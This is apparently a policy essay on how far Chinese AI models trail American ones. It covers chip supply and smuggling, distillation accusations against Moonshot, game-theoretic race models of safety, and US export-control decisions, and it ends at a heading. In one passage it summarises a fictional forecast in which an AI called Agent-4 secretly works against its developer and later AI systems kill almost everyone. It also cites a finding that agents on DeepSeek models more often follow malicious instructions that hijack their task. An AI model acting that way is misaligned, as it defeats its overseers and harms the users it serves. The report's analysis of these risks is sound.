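Low prices and open weights don't guarantee that people will use a model. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, against 89.8 for GPT-5. But NIST reported that a month after its release in November 2025, it had only a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same age. It had less than 5 percent as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since one copy can serve thousands of people and many customers use a model through its developer's service.

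China may gain influence and customers when others adopt a Chinese model, but much of the economic benefit goes to whoever uses the model well. Clark expected open models like K3 to drive a boom in entrepreneurship and to increase the "sovereign intelligence" of anyone able to run them. American companies, for example, can build products on K3 without sending Moonshot their data.

Wide use also requires chips, and the US has far more of them. scaling01 argued that in an all-out contest, a country's supply of advanced chips would determine how many copies of a model it could run and how fast. Comparing the two countries by use instead of by their best models could therefore favor either one.

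For routine work that both countries' models do reliably, price is probably a better guide than the lag, and Chinese models are cheaper. But price is a poor guide to the hardest tasks. K3.1 Pro failed all 12 attempts at the most secure of AISI's networks, and a lower price per attempt would not have changed that result.

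## Why Chinese models stay close behind: chips, distillation and shared research

Chinese developers have stayed close to the American frontier with far fewer chips. American officials mostly attribute this to smuggled chips and to training on the outputs of American models, while Chinese officials credit Chinese engineering. If the Americans are right, the US could lengthen its lead by cutting off China's access to both. Which explanation is right also affects whether American companies could slow down without China passing them.

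### What Huawei can make

AI chips differ too much in power for a simple count to be very useful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would have the same peak speed. This measure is rough because it ignores memory and software.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful, going by their specifications. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei's is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6 percent.

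Epoch based the 1.5 million figure on an estimate of how much memory Huawei could get. The best AI chips use stacks of very fast memory, which Chinese companies have only begun to make in quantity. Epoch expects half of Huawei's 2026 chips to use a slower kind. Most of the rest would depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only about 240,000 would use fast memory made in China. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese fast memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

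Other estimates are similar or lower. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire put Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even though he assumed it would make more chips than most analysts expected. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose figures Feith cites, estimates 1 to 2 percent for 2026, but it compares Huawei with all American production, which probably explains some of the difference.

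### Bought, smuggled and rented chips

If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips, they could hardly have stayed so close. They have also bought Nvidia chips legally, smuggled them and rented time on chips abroad. These are estimates of what China had around the end of 2025:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Chinese-made chips | About 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million (median 660,000) |
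| Chips rented from American cloud companies | 670,000 to 9 million |

The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Epoch put that at about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, and the 1.2 million in the table is calculated from that ratio. Its median estimate for smuggling is more than twice the documented amount because much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records also look suspicious. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

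Cloud rentals are the least certain part of China's compute supply. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, started with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents held by American cloud companies and allowed for what American AI developers rent. Its upper estimate of China's rentals is more than 13 times its lower one. Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and the post identifies none that have told the US government.

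In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and cloud access and got about 2.7 million. A colleague got 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI services must be using. The second estimate gives the first only limited support, because the colleague already knew Zakaria's answer and admitted to a good deal of guessing.

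The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. If Zakaria is right, everyone else had about six times as much compute as China, close to Dan Wang's estimate of a sevenfold American advantage. Jake Sullivan's figures imply an advantage of only about 2.5 to one. That would require Chinese companies to be renting around four million H100-equivalents, which is within the possible range but far more than would fit Zakaria's total. So the size of America's compute advantage depends largely on rentals that nobody outside the cloud companies can count.

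Even counting the smuggled chips, China probably owned only a little more compute than OpenAI used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's capacity at 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about half of it for research and training. China's supply has to serve dozens of AI developers and all their customers.

### The accusations against Moonshot

On July 22, 2026, six days after Kimi K3 came out, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of breaking the export rules. He said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Some later accounts, including McGuire's, omitted the word "likely".

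Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment at the time. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with the White House (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Beijing rejected the accusations and said China's AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

More detailed evidence, about a different deal, appeared in November. Bloomberg had seen financing documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The servers had Nvidia's B300 chips, which also need an American license. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, reported that the website of the servers' owner described it as a drone distributor. The owner had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputed the documents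 and said it had no business relationship with the owner.

If the documents are accurate, the export controls do seem to make compute much more expensive for Chinese developers. The rent was about four and a half times the going rate in the US, which a company would hardly pay if it could easily get banned chips. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips each, so the deal would cover only 256 chips, far too few to train a model like K3.

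Chinese companies can often rent chips abroad legally, because the US has not generally restricted selling them time on chips in other countries. Anthropic, citing the Financial Times, says that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. In November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described Moonshot looking for the same arrangement in Europe. Better policing of smugglers wouldn't stop these rentals, and the US would have to change its rules to do so.

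Smuggling and renting still don't fully explain why the lag is so short. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, compares the largest known training runs of 2025. xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computation as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. If training costs fall by a factor of four each year, as Dario Amodei guessed, better methods would take two and a half years to make up the difference, and Chinese models have never been that far behind. Grok 4 was an unusually large run, so the comparison exaggerates the usual gap in computation, but Chinese developers must also be getting more out of each chip or getting help from elsewhere.

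### What distillation can copy

Of the kinds of help Chinese developers get, American companies complain most about distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes several cases. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had another OpenAI model translate them, then used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

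If a student model already has most of the knowledge it needs, a small set of examples like this can teach it to lay out a long solution or plan a programming job, but can't pass on everything the teacher knows. The developer never sees the teacher's parameters, so it still has to build a strong base model, which takes most of the chips. It also can't collect answers that the teacher refuses to give. Distillation mainly reduces the work of research and data collection. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team can keep the answer to one expensive query to an American model and train on it again.

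Distillation therefore replaces only some of the chips a developer needs, so Anthropic, like McGuire, expects tighter chip controls to make distillation less useful.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Anthropic says Chinese developers get around its controls by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale through an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. In September, US authorities accused Chinese companies more generally of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

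A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and saw no evidence for them. They pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

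Xian's reply is a reason to doubt that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, since training a base model takes months. But it doesn't rule out distillation in the last stages of training, which can take weeks. Anthropic first released Fable on June 9, more than five weeks before K3 came out. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models.

As public evidence for the accusation, McGuire said in his Council on Foreign Relations interview that K3 often answers that it is Claude when users ask what it is, and that its writing resembles Fable's. This is suggestive, but people have posted a lot of Claude's output on the web, and any model trained on web pages will pick some of it up. Only Anthropic could check its records for suspicious accounts.

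Chinese officials have defended distillation in general without addressing particular companies. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some distillation might amount to intellectual property theft. The regulators replied that distillation was a standard technique in AI development. They were open to acting against actual theft but promised nothing specific, a US official told Reuters.

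The same official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side estimated how much distillation contributed. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model with and without answers from American models and compare the results, which no Chinese company has a reason to publish.

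### Research of their own

Some of China's progress clearly came from Chinese researchers. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason without knowing how OpenAI had done it. Luong argues that Chinese developers have made advances in model design and training that are now standard across the industry. One is the large "mixture of experts", which uses only the most relevant part of the model for each word. A big model built this way needs less computing power to run, which matters most to developers who are short of chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them at a time.

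Luong acknowledges that DeepSeek did not invent the mixture-of-experts design. With R1, DeepSeek showed that the design worked in a leading open model and helped popularize step-by-step reasoning. This is evidence of skill in improving known ideas, which Liang Wenfeng and Yao Shunyu also saw as China's strength. It is weaker evidence that Chinese developers would have found the next big idea on their own.

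Chinese companies publish these results, so American developers can read them. The big American companies now keep most of their methods secret, so their Chinese rivals often have to work backward from finished products. More published methods may now flow from China to the US than the other way.

People on both sides of the debate over tighter controls agree that China has the researchers to do this work. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, calls Chinese talent "world-class". In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate for the company that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute and "meaningfully lags only on compute". China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the US in 2024.

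Luong and Anthropic disagree about whether a shortage of chips helps or hurts research. Luong thinks it has pushed Chinese developers to look for alternatives to ever larger models. Anthropic argues that finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run many experiments before one works. Both are probably right, since a developer with few chips has more reason to look for efficient methods but can test fewer ideas. DeepSeek, the usual example of a developer succeeding with limited compute, had an unusually large supply of chips by Chinese standards. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that the hedge fund behind DeepSeek had spent about $180 million on two data centers, and that only four other companies in China had as many chips at the time.

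### Whether China would slow down too

The argument that China would slow down after catching up is that its developers learn so much from American models. A model trained on another model's answers has nothing left to copy once it is equally capable. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by whoever is ahead. Developers who are behind also save a lot of effort by knowing what works. Once OpenAI had shown that training a model to reason worked, DeepSeek could use its chips on that idea instead of testing 20 others.

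The record is consistent with this view but is only weak evidence for it. In May 2024, after a slow year for American models, the best Chinese model nearly matched the best American one on Epoch's index. No Chinese model moved ahead, but Chinese developers had only four months to try before OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

However, an American slowdown would leave in place much of what China depends on, most clearly chips. If Anthropic and OpenAI trained fewer models, Nvidia would still make chips, and cloud companies might have more of them to rent to Chinese customers. The US government could use China's reliance on American chips to slow it down, but a slowdown by American labs wouldn't do so automatically. Chinese researchers would also keep working, and Luong expects China's factories to supply training data that depends on neither American models nor the newest chips. That data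 is probably more useful for robots and industrial software than for general frontier models.

An invented example shows where the two views come apart. Suppose again that each country gains a point a month and that China is seven points behind when American companies stop completely. China can gain the first seven points at its usual pace in any case, because the models and ideas it needs already exist. The columns differ in how fast it could go after that:

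| Length of the American stop | China keeps its full pace | China manages half its pace | China can't go further alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 point behind | 1 point behind | 1 point behind |
| 12 months | 5 points ahead | 2.5 points ahead | Level |
| 24 months | 17 points ahead | 8.5 points ahead | Level |

China's progress would look the same under all of these assumptions for the first seven months, so the US would learn how independent China was only after losing its lead. That is a strong reason not to rely on China's dependence in a long unilateral pause. A pause much shorter than China's lag would be fairly safe under any of the assumptions.

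The middle column seems the most plausible. Chinese developers have shown they can do original work, but past the frontier they would have to find the next ideas themselves, with much less compute for experiments than American companies had when they led. No one knows whether half is the right fraction.

Each government's account of Chinese progress also fits poorly with what it wants. If distillation is the main reason China has caught up, as the US official said, an American slowdown would deprive China of much of what it learns from, and Scott Bessent's objection that "the Chinese won't pause" is somewhat weaker. When Beijing insists that China's progress is independent, it supports the Americans who say that slowing down would give China the lead.

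Hacking offers a partial test of how much Chinese labs rely on copying, without anyone having to slow down, because Anthropic's filters block public access to Claude's most advanced answers on the subject. K3's weakness at writing exploits fits the explanation in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that Moonshot had relied on copying. K3.1 Pro's success against AISI's simulated networks about three months later fits that explanation less well. Unless Moonshot found a way around the filters, it probably developed much of that skill itself.

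## Whether a lead makes developers more careful

Amodei and Anthropic want a longer lead partly because they expect developers who are well ahead to take more care. Mathematical models of a race between developers mostly support this idea, but they also suggest that publishing the size of the lead can be dangerous. These models fit real companies poorly. So far, how dangerous an AI system seemed explains companies' restraint better than how far ahead they were.

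### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

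A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. It accepts defeat as long as

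s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or more simply s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, because any more caution would tempt the runner-up to overtake it. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader chooses complete safety.

The model has no calendar, but it is easy to add one. If full precautions would delay a project by a year, a lead of six months is a Δ of 0.5. The table gives the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster under three sets of invented assumptions:

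| Lead | Precautions take 1 year, enmity 1 | Precautions take 1 year, enmity 0.5 | Precautions take 3 years, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 17% | 33% | 6% |
| 7 months | 58% | 100% | 19% |
| 24 months | 100% | 100% | 67% |

When enmity between developers is at its maximum, the leader spends exactly as much time on precautions as its lead allows, so a longer lead makes it more careful until it has time for every precaution. How much a given lead helps depends on how long safety work takes, and nobody knows that for advanced AI.

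Halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. This is a problem for using export controls to lengthen the lead, since the controls may also make China more hostile. If they doubled the lead from seven to 14 months but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader would be no safer.

### What publishing the lead does

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, and chance gives each a capability between 0 and 2. Their formulas give these results:

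| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so the danger is greatest when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are close in capability. Public information is therefore usually more dangerous than private information, but it can be safer when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill.

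Taken literally, this is an argument against CAISI and Epoch AI publishing their estimates at all. But in this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a country whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m × d))

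where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 0, the winner is a coin toss. As m grows very large, the result approaches the older model. With a score advantage of 0.5, a country wins 73 percent of the time if m is 2 and 95 percent of the time if m is 6.

Public information now leads countries that are far apart to compete less, and countries that are close to cut back on safety. When luck matters more, close rivals gain less by cutting safety, so the first effect becomes more important. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues with an enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information only when m was above about 6.

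The Cold War provides an example of each effect. At the end of the missile gap scare, in 1961, the US had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four, so accurate public figures might have calmed that race. But in 1957, Americans learned from the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, that they were a close second, and they sped up their own program. Both effects are therefore plausible, but two examples can't establish which is more common.

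No lead in AI has yet let anyone win outright, so the race does not look very decisive at the moment, and publishing good estimates probably does more good than harm. But the race could become more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race for the atomic bomb did so by 1942, once scientists knew roughly what it would take to build one. If AI began to speed up its own development dramatically, news that China was two weeks behind could be much more dangerous than it is today.

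Neither model accounts for errors in published estimates, though estimates of China's lag often differ by months. A company acts on the lead it believes it has, so an estimate that is too low would make it less careful even if its real lead were comfortable, and one that is too high could make it complacent. Since officials and journalists will quote some figure anyway, improving the estimates seems safer than not publishing any.

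### Where the models fit badly

The biggest problem in applying these models to the US and China is that neither country is a single team. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another, and usually less than seven months separates them. Suppose again that full precautions take a year, and apply the formula to each of the leader's rivals in turn:

| Rival | Lead over it | Its enmity | Safest level at which it won't try to overtake |
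|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 1 month | 0.3 | 28% |
| Chinese company | 7 months | 1 | 58% |

The leader has to worry about both, so it can choose only 28 percent. That figure wouldn't change if the lead over China grew to two years. A longer national lead would make American companies more careful only if something stopped them from racing one another, such as a law requiring the same precautions of all of them.

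Adding competitors is also dangerous in itself. In the earlier example with public capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five.

The original model also assumes that the race happens once and has a clear finish, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can lose and regain the lead within a year. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts every competitor equally. But an AI accident might hurt one company or country much more than the rest, which would give it more reason to be careful.

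In the basic model, the risk depends only on the winner's precautions, but people will use Chinese AI even if American AI is better. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well, both sides took less care, because each got only part of the benefit of its own caution. On the other hand, the models treat a rival's capability as fixed. If Chinese developers learn from American AI, an American company that slows down also slows its Chinese rivals, so caution reduces its lead less than the formula implies.

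A longer lead may even make the country behind more reckless. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in a model by Stafford and others, a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyzes when countries use a technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that a trailing country that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

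*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which fear of a disaster does not restrain anyone. The winner gains so much that competitors race as if there were no risk, however large the shared catastrophe would be.

All of this assumes that a leader wants to use its lead for safety. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The US built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after the German surrender.

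### Plans for using up a lead

In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, the American company OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-4 that does most of its research by September 2027. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and wants to shelve it. The company must decide whether to do so when the evidence is circumstantial and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

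A committee of company leaders and government officials votes on what to do, and the story has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that don't work, and in 2030 AI systems kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down:

| Date | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|
| October 2027 | OpenBrain is two months ahead and slows down. |
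| November 2027 | Its safer replacement speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. |
| December 2027 | DeepCent has caught up. |
| February 2028 | OpenBrain is ahead again, speeding up research 200 times to DeepCent's 150. |

OpenBrain regains its lead because the president shuts down the AI projects of its five closest American competitors and sells it most of their chips, which gives it five times as much compute as DeepCent. The forecast removes the domestic competition that would otherwise limit OpenBrain's caution. That competition was already fairly weak in the forecast, which put the other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. In reality, the nearest competitors of a leading American company have usually been American.

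The lead is two months in both endings, so it can't explain why the committee chooses differently. In the ending where the committee slows down, it does so because of public pressure and its own fears. But the short lead limits how careful OpenBrain can be afterward. In April 2028 some of its staff beg for more time to check a superintelligent AI, and the company goes ahead because DeepCent is so close. DeepCent is the kind of reckless laggard that worries some of the modelers. It suspects that its own AI is dangerous, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick fix, which fails.

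The AI Futures Project did not recommend the slowdown ending. In July 2026 it published the plan it did recommend, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, had proposed a set of Plans A to D in 2025. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists the options in the new version:

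| Plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to delay superintelligence and check each other's compliance. |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI projects. |
| C | The leader spends part of its lead on safety. |
| D | The leader races at full speed. |
| S | AI development stops indefinitely. |

Plan C is closest to what Amodei proposed in 2025. Plan A gains ten years, more than eight times the longest American lead that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Plan A needs China's agreement because the present lead is too short to provide that much time.

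Plan A would also prevent anyone from getting far ahead. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it would let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability and require them to publish how they train their models. In the 2013 model, rivals are especially dangerous when they are close together and well informed, so the plan depends on the agreement to forbid corner-cutting that would otherwise give them an advantage, and on openness to make violations easier to detect. Armstrong and his co-authors also thought that agreements could help teams avoid a race to the bottom.

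### A promise that depends on competitors

Anthropic has made part of its caution depend on being ahead. Under its earlier safety policy, it promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Even under the earlier policy, the company had reserved the right to change key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, as an Anthropic employee, writing personally, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

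The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three promises about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. | It will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead". |
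| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. | It will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good. |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. | It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but won't necessarily delay. |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is likely to have doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Whether the first promise now applies therefore depends mainly on Anthropic's competitors.

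The policy doesn't mention China in these promises or specify how many months count as a significant lead. A long lead over Chinese developers would not be enough if OpenAI or Google were about to build a similar model. Both were close behind Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in early December, so it would be hard for Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up.

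None of the promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the race models predict the most danger. Anthropic justifies this by arguing that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the promises don't cover, but the decision would be its own.

### What restricted releases show

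Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview from April 2026 until the similar Fable 5 became publicly available in June, the clearest recent case of a leading company holding back a model.

The lead over China doesn't explain well why the restriction began in April or ended in June, because no Chinese model came close to Mythos Preview before Anthropic released Fable 5. The lead did make the restriction more useful by giving software companies more time to make repairs.

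Anthropic's lead over other American companies explains even less of its caution. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview on the simulated network attack within about a month. If Anthropic had been careful only because it was ahead of OpenAI, it would presumably have released Mythos Preview more widely then, but it waited about another month. Anthropic's stated reason, the danger to software, fits the facts better than either lead. Government pressure is another explanation for caution in American releases more generally, since Washington has delayed or restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

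Holding back a release also differs from the caution in the race models, where precautions slow development. Anthropic's own staff could still use Mythos Preview. The restriction probably cost the company sales, but there is no sign that it delayed the next model.

A company that is behind can also show some restraint. Moonshot, for example, says it curbed Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, though only mildly. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the lead was much smaller than he had imagined in 2025, but he had become more worried about how fast AI was improving.

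## Whether new estimates changed US policy

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US government stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again, approved sales of a much faster chip, and then restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. By most measurements, the best Chinese models stayed between four and nine months behind US models throughout. Officials often mentioned the lead when explaining their policies, but they were also negotiating over trade, hearing from Nvidia and dealing with scandals.

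The best chances to separate these influences came after DeepSeek-R1, in the spring of 2026, after Kimi K3 and around that autumn's summits.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the chip reversals of 2025

On January 27, 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell sharply, President Trump told House Republicans in Florida that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries". He also thought cheaper AI could be good for American companies.

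Some of the government's main AI policies were already under way. On January 13, a week before R1 came out, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan on January 23, four days before the market fell. R1 may have influenced the plan's contents, but it probably wasn't the reason Trump ordered it.

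Senator Josh Hawley responded within days with a bill to cut off most trade and joint research in AI with China, and in February two House members proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices. The House members worried that the app would send Americans' data to Beijing, a risk that depends on how many people use the app rather than on how far behind the model is. Congress passed neither bill that year.

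Chip sales are a better test of the influence of estimates, because the administration could decide on them without Congress. Nvidia had designed the H20, a slower chip, to stay within limits the US set in 2023. Soon after the market fall, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on China asked the White House to consider restricting the H20, citing DeepSeek. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip to China, which Nvidia expected to cost $5.5 billion. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The trade war was also at its height, and American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent that month.

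In July the government reversed itself and promised Nvidia the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. He also said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the US wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

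The administration banned the H20 and lifted the ban three months later. R1 may well have contributed to the ban. The deal over magnets can explain why the government lifted it, but a change in the estimated lead can't, because David Sacks, the administration's AI official, kept his estimate at three to six months throughout.

### CAISI's mandate and the H200

R1 probably had more effect on what the government measured. The Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and NIST says CAISI's duties include assessing the adoption of foreign AI systems, the state of international competition, and any security flaws or foreign influence in adversaries' AI. The US already had a body for testing AI models, but the plan gave it the job of comparing US models with Chinese ones.

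CAISI published its first evaluation under this order at the end of September 2025. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks but did not estimate the lag in months. Much of it covered security and use. CAISI found that software agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents running on the best American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. It also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

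Lutnick said the evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind", which sounds like a longer lag than Sacks's three to six months. Both statements could be defended, since Sacks was comparing countries and Lutnick was talking about one company, but each also suited the speaker's argument. Sacks was warning against too much regulation, and the warning is more persuasive if China is close behind. Lutnick wanted to persuade people not to rely on foreign AI, which is easier if they think it is bad.

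Ten weeks later, on December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the peak speed of the H20. In July, Lutnick had defended selling Nvidia's fourth-best chip. By the following May, Reuters described the H200 as Nvidia's second most powerful.

Trump defended this decision by saying that it would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and pointed out that Nvidia's newest chips were not part of the deal. Nvidia had lobbied hard for access to China, and Sacks had argued since the summer that staying out of the market would only help Huawei. These arguments and Nvidia's lobbying explain the decision at least as well as any estimate of the US lead does. CAISI's findings could also have contributed, since selling chips to a rival looks less risky if the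 rival is far behind.

### Spring 2026

In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum on distillation. Chris McGuire said in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations that it accused China of distillation on a massive scale. In May CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier. In mid-May Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, where the two governments discussed AI safety. Around the same time, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip.

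The memorandum can't have been a response to CAISI's finding, because it came first. The three leading American developers had been making the same complaint about distillation, so the government had a source for it that didn't depend on any estimate of China's lag.

CAISI published its figure early enough to influence the summit, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent credited the American lead with making talks possible. Lawder reported that Bessent also called keeping that lead "of utmost importance." Clearing Chinese companies to buy a faster chip seems to work against this goal, unless such sales mainly hurt Huawei. Bessent also said he knew nothing about the approvals, which suggests that the administration had no single policy based on the size of the lead.

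Anthropic's Mythos gave the administration another reason to talk to China. The Treasury was already working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software, and Bessent expected Google and OpenAI to make similar advances soon. Criminals with such models would be a danger to both countries whether China was three months behind or 12. But the lag affects how soon an openly downloadable Chinese model might have the same abilities. Based on CAISI's figure, that would have been around the end of 2026, which left some time for talks, but not much.

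Trade negotiations seem to explain the H200 approvals better than new estimates of the US lead do. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was in Beijing for the summit, and both governments wanted to preserve a truce over tariffs and export restrictions. The chips' possible effect on Chinese AI doesn't seem to have been decisive either way.

### Kimi K3 and the proposed ban on Chinese models

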